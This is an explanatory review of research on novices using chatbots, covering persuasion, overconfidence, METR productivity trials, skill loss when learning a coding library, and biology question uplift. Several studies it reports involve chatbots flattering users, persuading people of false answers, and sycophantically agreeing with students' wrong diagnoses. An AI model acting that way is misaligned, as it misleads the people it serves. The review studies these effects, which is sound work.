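Most people who already had a firm view kept it when the chatbot only asserted a different answer, but far more changed their minds when it explained its answer. The conversation added reasons and replies to objections as well as fluent prose, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded them.

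Explanations made students more likely to accept false answers, but increased their acceptance of correct answers much more. On the earlier questions, when students received no feedback, bare statements persuaded 25% of those who disagreed with the assistant when the statements were true and 32% when they were false. Conversations persuaded 81% when the assistant's answer was true and 48% when it was false. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

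This advantage of true answers depended on how confident people were at the start. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true answers were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones among people who had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point more among people who had been 50% confident. Confident people often have some knowledge to test an argument against. People who were unsure, as novices usually are, were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one.

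People seem to start with high trust in the assistant and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes. In the second experiment, nobody learned whether the assistant had been right. On the fifth question, it persuaded 89% of the people who had received four wrong answers in a row and 90% of those who had received four right ones. When students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each question, the figures were 61% and 95%.

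Real tasks don't always provide that evidence. A program that crashes shows at once that something is wrong, but a lamp can light despite faulty wiring, which makes bad advice look good.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary chatbot that made a mistake, because the assistants were trying to persuade. But many students followed the adviser even though they had been warned that it might not always be correct.

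### Agreement with what the novice already thought

In the same experiments, an assistant that flattered the person in its first message was more likely to win the argument, though this is only a correlation. On matched questions, GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations and the newer GPT-5 in 8%. A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

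*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured how an agreeable chatbot affects novices on a technical task. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave them two small programs that trained a model to sort data into two classes, each with four deliberate errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program, using an agreeable chatbot for one and a more corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

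For example, one of the models was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely to do well on new data. A student might ask how to fix underfitting, the opposite problem. The agreeable chatbot tended to accept the student's diagnosis and help fix underfitting, while the corrective one tended to point out the mistake first.

| Measure | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
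|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of interactions with over-reliance | 47.4% | 3% |

The 5% improvement with the agreeable chatbot was too small to distinguish from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and relied on them to a similar degree overall, but the quality of the advice they relied on differed. One student received code for an irrelevant fix, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run.

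Before and after each session, Bo and colleagues also asked the students how strongly they believed 12 statements about the program. Students held their mistaken beliefs less firmly or gave them up after using the corrective chatbot, but showed no reliable change after using the agreeable one.

The gap between two ordinary chatbots would probably be smaller. In this study, one chatbot was instructed to agree, and both received information about the student's misconceptions from another model that had seen the solutions. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories. In pilot tests, people who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both chatbots, because they hadn't offered a theory for the agreeable one to support. A novice with no theory may therefore be safer from this problem than one who knows just enough to form a wrong one.

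Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference in how readily the chatbots agreed with them or offered other ideas. Another 5 noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. Students felt that their work had improved more with the corrective chatbot, but they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable.

Correcting students didn't always work either. One student insisted that the model wasn't overfitting, ignored the corrective chatbot's accurate advice, and later rated its reliability low because it had disagreed. Another student did worse with the agreeable chatbot and blamed this on having asked it the wrong questions.

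## Whether people can tell how well they did with a chatbot's help

Someone who finishes a task with a chatbot has more to go on than someone who only reads its answer. They have seen the work take shape, and they may remember where they hesitated or overruled the chatbot. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people can judge how well they have done. (A journal later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.)

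### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In the first study, 246 adults in the United States solved 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, which require no knowledge of law. In one, they read a short argument about lie detectors and chose what its author was implying. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, appeared beside each problem. People had to send it at least one message per problem, and a button let them copy the whole problem to paste into the chat. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

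Participants got 12.98 right on average but thought they had got 16.50. Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score.

ChatGPT almost certainly helped. In an earlier study, 3,543 people tried the same problems without help and averaged 9.45. But GPT-4o averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it alone 100 times, so people would have done slightly better, on average, by copying all its answers.

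Solving the problems barely changed what people thought of their performance. Before starting, they predicted they would get 15.96 right with ChatGPT, close to their estimate afterwards. This fits Moore and Healy's suggestion that people who are unsure how they did rely on what they expected. Their estimate of how many they could get right alone was also the same before and after using ChatGPT, at 11.6.

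People also overrated ChatGPT, guessing that it would have solved 17 or 18 of the problems by itself. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who works this way and believes the chatbot is usually right will also believe they did well, so people's estimates of their own scores may have been mostly estimates of ChatGPT's.

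### The comparison with people working alone

To find out whether people overestimate more with ChatGPT than without it, Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study, in which they gave the same problems to 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it. They also promised a bonus to people whose estimates came close to their real scores, in case people in the first study hadn't bothered to think about how they had done. (In the end, everyone received the bonus of 50 pence.)

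| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The overestimate was no larger with ChatGPT than without it. ChatGPT users scored 3.60 higher than people working alone and estimated their scores 3.51 higher. Judging from the published statistics, the margin of error on the difference between the two overestimates is about three-quarters of a problem either way, so ChatGPT could have made people slightly more overconfident, but probably not much more.

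People also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". If we read those ratings as percentages, people with ChatGPT were about 85% confident and 67% accurate, while people without it were about 75% confident and 49% accurate. On this measure, people with ChatGPT were overconfident by 18 points, and people without it by 27. Both groups were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (AUC 0.62 with ChatGPT, 0.61 without).

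The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people they recruited to work alone but only 5 of the 250 they recruited to use ChatGPT, which weakens the comparison. Most of the excluded people had finished too quickly. Those who remained in the unaided group may have been more careful than average, and it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower their estimates.

Still, the result agrees with the rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where a chatbot that was right about two-thirds of the time would leave its users as overconfident as people working alone. GPT-4o got 68% of the law-school problems right. If people used a newer model that solved nearly all of them, a guess of 17 would be too low.

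Aalto University led the research, and its announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overestimate to AI. It doesn't mention that the people who worked alone overestimated their scores by just as much.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

An average can hide differences between strong and weak performers. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves most, while people who do well are more accurate or even underestimate themselves. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts the best-known result, from 1999, in which students who scored in the bottom quarter thought on average that they had done better than 62% of their peers, placing themselves about 50 percentile points too high.

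The usual explanation is that doing a task and judging the result take much the same skill. For example, someone who can't follow an argument can't tell that they have misread it. If this holds for work done with a chatbot, the people who most need help will be the least likely to notice mistakes.

Some statisticians and psychologists think the pattern may be partly or wholly an artefact of regression to the mean, which occurs because extreme scores are partly due to luck. Suppose everyone taking a 20-question test has the same ability and would average 10 over many tests, and everyone thinks they got 12. Luck spreads their actual scores from 7 to 13. The lowest scorers then overestimate by 5 and the highest underestimate by 1, which looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect even though everyone in this example is equally good at judging themselves.

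To deal with this objection, Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying skill separately from their score:

actual chance of solving a problem = Φ(skill)

chance the person believes they have = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

The standard function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Bias shifts everyone's self-estimates up or down. Noise above 1 makes the self-estimates of weak and strong performers more similar than their skills justify. The researchers count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if bias is above 0 and noise is above 1. In the example of equal ability, the model should attribute the differences in score to luck.

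The model gave a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78 for the earlier group working without AI, and a bias of 0.45 and noise of 1.01 for the ChatGPT users in the first study.

| Long-run score out of 20 | Self-estimate without AI | Self-estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, the weakest of these three people overestimates their score by 3 problems, and the strongest underestimates theirs by about 1. With ChatGPT, all three overestimate their scores by 2 to 3.5 problems. The Dunning-Kruger effect disappears here because stronger performers become overconfident too, while the weakest person's estimate hardly changes.

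The second study found a similar difference in noise (1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it), though the margin of error for ChatGPT users was wide enough to allow a mild Dunning-Kruger effect. It did not replicate the difference in bias. In the first study, bias was about twice as large with ChatGPT as in the earlier unaided group, but in the second it was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without it, too close to distinguish. The second comparison is more reliable because the researchers recruited both groups for the same study and offered them the same bonus.

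Dolan (2025) writes in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers using AI overestimated their scores by similar amounts. That roughly describes the model's output, but not the raw scores. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems on average and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Luck would produce some of that difference, and so would the maximum score of 20, since someone who got 16 right can't overestimate by more than 4.

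ChatGPT may also have made people's performance more similar, leaving little difference in skill for them to misjudge. More than half of the people in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16. If most of someone's answers come from the chatbot, their own reasoning ability affects their score less and predicts it less well. Fernandes and colleagues accept that ChatGPT may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance", in which case they would still not know how well they did.

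### Does knowing about AI help?

People who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, worse at judging their results. After finishing the problems, ChatGPT users rated their knowledge of AI on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported a better technical understanding did not score any higher on the problems, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The relationship is weak, with technical understanding accounting for about 4% of the variation in how far off people were.

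In Aalto University's announcement, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but a correlation can't establish that one causes the other. People rated their own knowledge, so those who generally think well of themselves would report both a good understanding of AI and a high score. The questionnaire also came last, so people who thought they had done well on the problems may have rated their understanding of AI more generously. Neither study included AI training, so neither shows what effect training would have.

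### Planning events and making diagnoses

Colombatto and colleagues tested a different kind of task, in which people wrote an event plan instead of picking an answer. They found that GPT-4's advice raised people's confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, where people chose whether to see the advice, the researchers also compared confidence with the quality of the plans.

Among people who took the advice, those who had felt more confident about planning the event produced slightly less complete plans. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence went with covering about 2 percentage points fewer of the steps in the model answer. Among people who declined the advice, the same increase went with covering about 2 points more, though this could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that AI advice disrupts people's sense of how well they are doing.

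This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and people chose their own group. They also rated their confidence before the task, so the ratings show how well they could predict the quality of their plans, not how well they could judge a finished plan.

There is also a simpler explanation. GPT-4's advice was long and detailed, and more than half of the plans by people who took it were over 80% similar to it. Confident planners copied less of it, so they would have covered fewer of its steps even if they understood their own abilities perfectly.

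*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* found that people were overconfident when they handed over judgement to AI, but underconfident when they handed over memory as well. The published version of the study, *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026), also reports that confidence matched accuracy best when people worked unaided.

The underconfidence might arise because support for both raises accuracy by more than people realise, or because people feel they did so little of the work that they stop trusting the result. The experiment shows that more help doesn't always make people more overconfident.

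It may also help to explain why the ChatGPT users overestimated their scores. The law-school problems stayed on the screen and required no outside knowledge, so people had little to remember and mainly relied on ChatGPT for judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot how to rewire a switch relies on it both for the facts and for deciding what to do with them. On this evidence, she might even end up underconfident, though the evidence comes from a diagnostic task, which is very different from household wiring.

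### Experienced programmers

Even people experienced with a task can misjudge how much AI is helping them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they already contributed to, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could use AI tools from the first half of 2025, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, tasks took 19% longer, but the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

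They were misjudging speed, not quality, and most of them could presumably have spotted bad code. But to know how much time AI has saved, a person has to compare the same task done with and without it, and nobody gets to see both. Novices make this mistake too, as in the simple tasks that took people twice as long with AI as they had expected. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) points out that people need an accurate idea of their own abilities and the tool's to decide when to hand work over, and that they can't directly see how a language model works.

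In August 2025, METR began a second experiment using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though the margins of error on both figures include no change. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part so that they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

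If the 18% figure is roughly right, a programmer who still thought AI made the work about 20% faster would have gone from badly wrong to nearly right within a year, without getting better at judging. The tools have kept improving since. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

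The programmers may have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks the programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

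## Whether people mistake the chatbot's ability for their own

A novice can judge correctly how a job went and still be wrong about what she could do without the chatbot. The woman who replaced her light switch got the order of the steps and the choice of terminals from the chatbot, and she followed its instructions. Before she fits another switch alone, she has to work out how much of the success came from her own ability.

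People who mistake the chatbot's ability for their own may work without it when they still need it. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

### Help that arrives before people have tried

Even before chatbots, people had trouble separating their own ability from outside help. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 people to find out when people fail to notice how much they rely on help. The tasks tested memory for facts, memory for particular experiences, and problem solving. In all three, people judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to take it.

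Delaying a hint might help people judge their own ability, because it gives them time to try the problem alone. Suppose someone has to rearrange the letters TIUCCIR into a word and is told immediately that it starts with CIR. She sees "circuit" almost at once, but she can't tell whether she would have found it without the hint, because she never tried and the answer now looks obvious. If the hint comes a minute later, she either already has the word or knows that she was stuck. Having to ask for the hint could have a similar effect, since she must first decide that she needs it and will probably remember asking.

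By this reasoning, a chatbot should distort people's view of their own ability less than help that appears unasked, such as code that an editor fills in while the programmer is typing, because chatbot users have to type a question. But the reply comes within seconds, and many people ask before they have tried anything. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, for instance, asked for advice on most of the film questions. People who ask so frequently learn little about which questions they could have answered alone.

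Merely having a chatbot available might also raise people's confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* mentions one possible reason: people mistake access to knowledge, for instance through a phone, for knowledge of their own.

### Explaining something after asking ChatGPT

Researchers have looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in two studies involving ChatGPT. The earlier one, *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024), concerned people's understanding of ChatGPT itself. In the spring of 2023, 170 students who were not majoring in computer science rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at an average of 4.17 out of 7.

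Next, 80 of the students wrote a step-by-step account of how ChatGPT produces its replies, and their ratings fell. About 36% of these accounts described only how to use ChatGPT or what it can do, as in "I ask it questions and it answers me". The other 90 students read a university's warning against handing in text written by AI. Their ratings rose, although the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that these students may have felt they should understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or may have had a loose idea of what "understanding" meant.

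This experiment didn't test what people think they have learned from a chatbot. Its most relevant result is the rise after the warning, which suggests that reading almost anything about a subject can make people feel they understand it, much as the useless landing video made people feel they could fly a plane. Students who tried and failed to explain ChatGPT lost the illusion that they understood it, but they were as likely as before to say they would hand in its text, though few had seemed keen to do so in the first place (2.90 out of 7 on average).

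*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, tested what people take away from a chatbot's answers. The students had to explain the answers to four questions. One group first asked a customised version of ChatGPT the questions, and it gave answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same answers directly, and a third received none. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

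The gap between the predictions and the later ratings was largest in the ChatGPT group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who received the same texts without ChatGPT, according to both human coders and computer measures of the writing.

Both groups had the same texts, so the quality of ChatGPT's answers can't explain the difference. Getting the text from a chatbot must have led people to expect more of themselves, to take in less of what they read, or both. They may have read less carefully because they were used to being able to ask again. The experiment was small, though, and a change in people's self-ratings doesn't show how accurate either rating was.

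The result seems to conflict with Fisher and Oppenheimer's finding that people judge their own ability more accurately when they have to choose to get help. But these students asked ChatGPT because the experiment required it, so asking wasn't a sign to them that they were stuck.

### Chatbot summaries compared with web links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, in which chatbot users thought they had learned less than search engine users did. One might expect the opposite if getting answers from a chatbot inflates people's sense of what they know.

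In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, read up on the subject with either ChatGPT or Google, and then wrote the advice. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it.

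The chatbot users thought they had learned less, and the advice they wrote suggests they were right. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, describes their advice as shorter, less factual and more generic than that of people who had used web links. Readers who didn't know which tool each writer had used found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

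The differences remained in the second and third experiments. The second tested whether ChatGPT had simply given people fewer facts, by giving 1,979 people the same information either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The third kept everyone on Google and compared ordinary links with AI Overview, the summary Google writes in response to a search. In another experiment, people used a chatbot that added live web links to its summaries, but they had little interest in opening the links once they had read a summary. They too reported shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search.

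The advice participants wrote is an imperfect measure of what they knew. They received the same payment however good their advice was, so someone who had learned a lot from ChatGPT but made little effort to write it down would look the same as someone who had learned little. The lower self-ratings are harder to explain by lack of effort.

### Why the results can both be true

The two sets of results came from different comparisons. *Overconfidence without Understanding* compared ChatGPT users with people who were given a text, while Melumad and Yun compared ChatGPT users with people who had looked through web links. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the web itself inflates confidence. A chatbot could therefore leave people more confident than plain reading does, but less confident than a search engine does.

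The researchers also asked different questions. Melumad and Yun's participants reported how much they had learned, while the 102 students predicted how well they could explain something. A person can know that she has learned less than others and still overestimate what she can do. Suppose one woman reads web pages about vegetable gardens and expects to answer seven of ten questions, but can answer only six. Another reads a chatbot's summary and expects to answer six, but can answer only three. The chatbot user rates herself lower, but she overestimates her score by three questions, compared with one for the web user. Melumad and Yun's results show that chatbot users were right to rate themselves lower, but not whether they rated themselves low enough.

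The timing of these self-assessments also matters, because people find gaps in their knowledge when they try to use it. The students who had used ChatGPT made their high predictions before they had written anything. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several ways of studying with a language model among 85 people. Their perceived understanding was closest to their actual understanding when they had to write explanations for their future selves, though this took more effort than the other methods.

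The confidence of the woman with the light switch is probably least reliable just after the lamp comes on, because she has succeeded once with help and hasn't yet tried without it. That is also when she is likely to decide whether to do the kitchen as well.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a much more technical skill than writing gardening advice. Their 52 participants regularly used the programming language Python, and most had been programming for at least four years, but none had used Trio. Trio is a library, or package of ready-made code, for writing programs that do several things at once.

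Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. Both groups had instructions and web search, so the experiment compares a chatbot plus the web with the web alone. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

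All 26 people with the assistant finished the second program, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The people with the assistant were not reliably faster, and they did worse on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for people who had used the assistant and 67% for those who hadn't. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code.

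People who used the assistant seem to have known that they learned less. They rated their learning lower on a seven-point scale than the other group did. In written comments, one said that using the assistant had made them "lazy", and another that they had "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But they gave these ratings and comments after the quiz, so they may have realised this only when they tried to answer the questions. Asking them to predict their performance before the quiz would have shown whether they already knew.

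The assistant's users may also have underestimated their shortfall. They scored much lower on the quiz than the other group but found it about equally difficult. If they had known how many questions they were getting wrong, they might have found it harder. This is weak evidence, because people judge difficulty by more than their own score.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the assistant's users into six groups according to how they had used it. (They had no recording for one person, and the six groups cover 24 people.)

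| Use of the assistant | People | Average time in minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
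| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged 33% on the quiz. The 12 who used it to understand the code or the concepts averaged 69%, about the same as people without the assistant. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, results differed so much between users that a novice who knew only the average loss of 17 points could not estimate her own loss well.

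A user couldn't tell from the finished program how much she had learned. Shen and Tamkin note that people who had the assistant write all the code worked in nearly the same way as people who did that and then asked follow-up questions, yet the two groups' quiz scores differed by 47 points.

Making mistakes may have given participants without the assistant a better idea of their ability. They typically ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for those with the assistant. Some errors came from misunderstandings of how Trio works, which people had to correct to fix the errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without the assistant learned more. Fixing errors should also help people judge their ability, as a delay before a hint does, because someone who gets stuck and then solves the problem has evidence of what she can do alone.

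Programmers who use AI at work report similar doubts. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the 13 junior developers interviewed thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. One said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These developers didn't take credit for the AI's ability, at least when an interviewer asked. But someone can believe that AI makes learning shallower without knowing which particular things they have failed to learn.

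### The "LLM fallacy"

In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) gave that name to the error of treating work done with a large language model (LLM) as proof of one's unaided ability. They expect it in programming, analysis, creative writing and the skills people list on a CV. For instance, someone who uses a chatbot to write fluent emails in a language she barely speaks might come to overrate her command of that language.

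Kim and colleagues give several reasons why people mistake a chatbot's ability for their own. The user and the chatbot exchange requests and drafts until it is unclear who contributed what. The result reads like the work of a skilled person, which users may take as a sign of their own skill. Users also do less of the thinking themselves and can't see how the model arrived at its output.

The paper contains no experiment, and Kim and colleagues describe their examples as recurring patterns that still need controlled tests. Some of the examples may not involve a mistaken belief. Kim and colleagues cite job applicants whose polished work doesn't match what they can do unaided, but an applicant may know about the gap and send the work anyway.

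Koch's broader model separates the quality of people's work, how well they understand it, how good they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their competence (their calibration). Koch argues that AI improves people's work far more than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the work, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

The claim that good work can hide a lack of learning has the best support. Shen and Tamkin found this in programming, and Maier and colleagues found that better practice scores in fractions didn't carry over to a test without the assistant. Koch also cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. A plain tutor based on GPT-4 raised students' performance by 48% while they used it, but they did 17% worse than the control group when they later worked without AI.

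There is much less evidence that people then take credit for the AI's part. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, solving law-school problems with ChatGPT didn't raise people's estimates of how many they could solve alone. Their estimates were about two problems too high compared with the scores of people who worked alone, but the people who worked alone overestimated their own scores by even more. Melumad and Yun's participants felt less ownership of advice they had written after reading an AI summary, although the fallacy would predict that they felt just as much.

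Evidence on the other side comes from the 102 students, whose predictions about their own explanations were least accurate after they had used ChatGPT. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards an AI's expressed confidence. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. This is close to what Kim and colleagues have in mind, but people in Li's experiment picked up the AI's certainty and needn't have believed that its skill was their own.

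Koch's claim about calibration goes further than its main source supports. In one of his charts, he presents the law-school study as showing that the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI. But when Fernandes and colleagues directly compared people with and without ChatGPT, the gap was practically the same.

The disagreement may partly depend on how visible the AI's contribution is. Kim and colleagues expect the fallacy only when people can't easily tell their own part from the model's. Someone who pastes a law-school problem into a chatbot and copies the answer knows where it came from. After an hour of trading drafts with a chatbot, it is harder to tell who contributed what, and it may get harder still as people forget which ideas were theirs. Kim and colleagues propose experiments that vary how visible the help is, which would test this directly.

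Better models can justify people's trust in a chatbot's answers, but they won't stop people from mistaking its skill for their own, and people will see fewer errors that might reveal the mistake. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, and they expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which can write whole programs with little human involvement. But people who hand over that much work may find it easier to see that it isn't theirs.

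## Novices on technical problems at a screen: biology questions and code

Difficult questions and small programs are convenient for testing novices because people can complete them at a screen and researchers can mark the results. Zhang and colleagues used hard biology questions to compare novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet. Their study is the closest test so far of whether chatbots leave novices more overconfident than other sources do. Programming studies add a problem that quiz questions don't have, because a program can seem to work when something is wrong with it.

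### Biology questions with chatbots or the internet alone

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone from task to task. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single coding task.

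People with chatbots could choose among several models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others searched the web without Google's AI summaries. People had between an hour and a half and 13 hours, depending on the task, and every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100.

After a statistical adjustment, overall accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with chatbots, a little over three times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Scores were low partly because many questions required people to pick every true statement from a list.

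On two tests of practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5% and 10% with the internet alone, and 28% and 41% with chatbots. Biology experts without AI scored 22% and 31% on the same tests, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

Chatbots did not help with one long planning exercise, on which people scored 58% without them and 53% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the research paper that explained the method, and they think this did much of the work a chatbot would otherwise have done. If so, a chatbot may add little for someone who already has the right manual. (The researchers also accidentally left part of the exercise out of the instructions, so its scores are harder to interpret.)

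The same ten people produced all the written and multiple-choice results, and only one or two of them answered each question. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how well they did, so they had no financial reason to think hard about their confidence ratings.

### How confident the novices were

People with chatbots were more confident than people with the internet alone at every half-hourly check. Zhang and colleagues used calibration curves to compare confidence with scores and found that both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with chatbots scored about 45% on average, and those with the internet alone scored about 35%. Chatbot users also scored higher at every level of stated confidence above 40%.

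Their confidence ratings also clustered between 90 and 100, while the other group's were more spread out. This could have made them more overconfident on average even though they were better calibrated, as in the invented example of two groups giving 100 answers each.

Zhang and colleagues don't report each group's mean confidence, so their paper doesn't show whether chatbots narrowed or widened the average gap between confidence and scores. On the two tests of laboratory problems, scores rose by 23 and 31 points, so confidence could have risen by the same amounts without widening the gap. On the planning exercise, scores didn't improve, so any rise in confidence would have made people more overconfident.

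In the paper, a language model read what people had written about their work and marked whether they expressed confidence. The share of responses that did so was 33 percentage points higher with chatbots (margin of error 12 to 52). This doesn't measure how sure people were that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues also think that chatbot users' responses often contained text written by a chatbot, so some of the confident wording may not have been the users' own. By the same method, frustration was 39 points more common with chatbots.

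None of these ratings measured what people thought they could do alone. But one chatbot user wrote that they felt they were finding answers more than learning the principles behind them.

### Relying on chatbots too little

Chatbots working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a test of laboratory techniques, chatbots scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research, the figures were about 60% and 42%.

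Novices who deferred more to the chatbots tended to score higher, which suggests that some of the others lost marks by relying on them too little. But this is only a correlation. People may, for instance, have deferred more on easier questions, which chatbots are also more likely to get right.

In their written comments, 83% of the novices mentioned checking a chatbot's output at least once, and 52% mentioned being unsure which of several chatbots to believe. One noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about a laboratory step and looked for outside evidence. Using several chatbots can reveal such conflicts, but a person who knows no biology may then choose the wrong answer.

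Novices may also be bad at asking for help. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) found that students with more technical experience gave AI clearer context and broke problems into parts, while novices tended to turn to it only when they ran into trouble. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, suggests that its participants may also have struggled to get the most out of the models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience writing prompts and evaluating language models, so ordinary novices might do worse.

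On one test, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, novices with chatbots scored 28% and the best chatbot alone scored 21%, so the novices seemed to add something of their own. However, a few participants had come across questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

Novices in the biology study relied too little on chatbots, which were far more accurate than they were, so ignoring the chatbots was usually the worse mistake. In the experiments where people accepted bad advice about films and puzzles, the researchers had made sure that the chatbot was often wrong. People can also rely too little on a chatbot and still be overconfident. Suppose a chatbot is right half the time, and a novice overrules it so often that she scores 25%. If she is 80% sure of her answers, she is overconfident by 55 points, even though she would have done better by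 trusting the chatbot more.

### Code that works but isn't secure

A program can run without errors and still let an attacker in, so security is a hard test of whether people can judge the code a chatbot helps them write.

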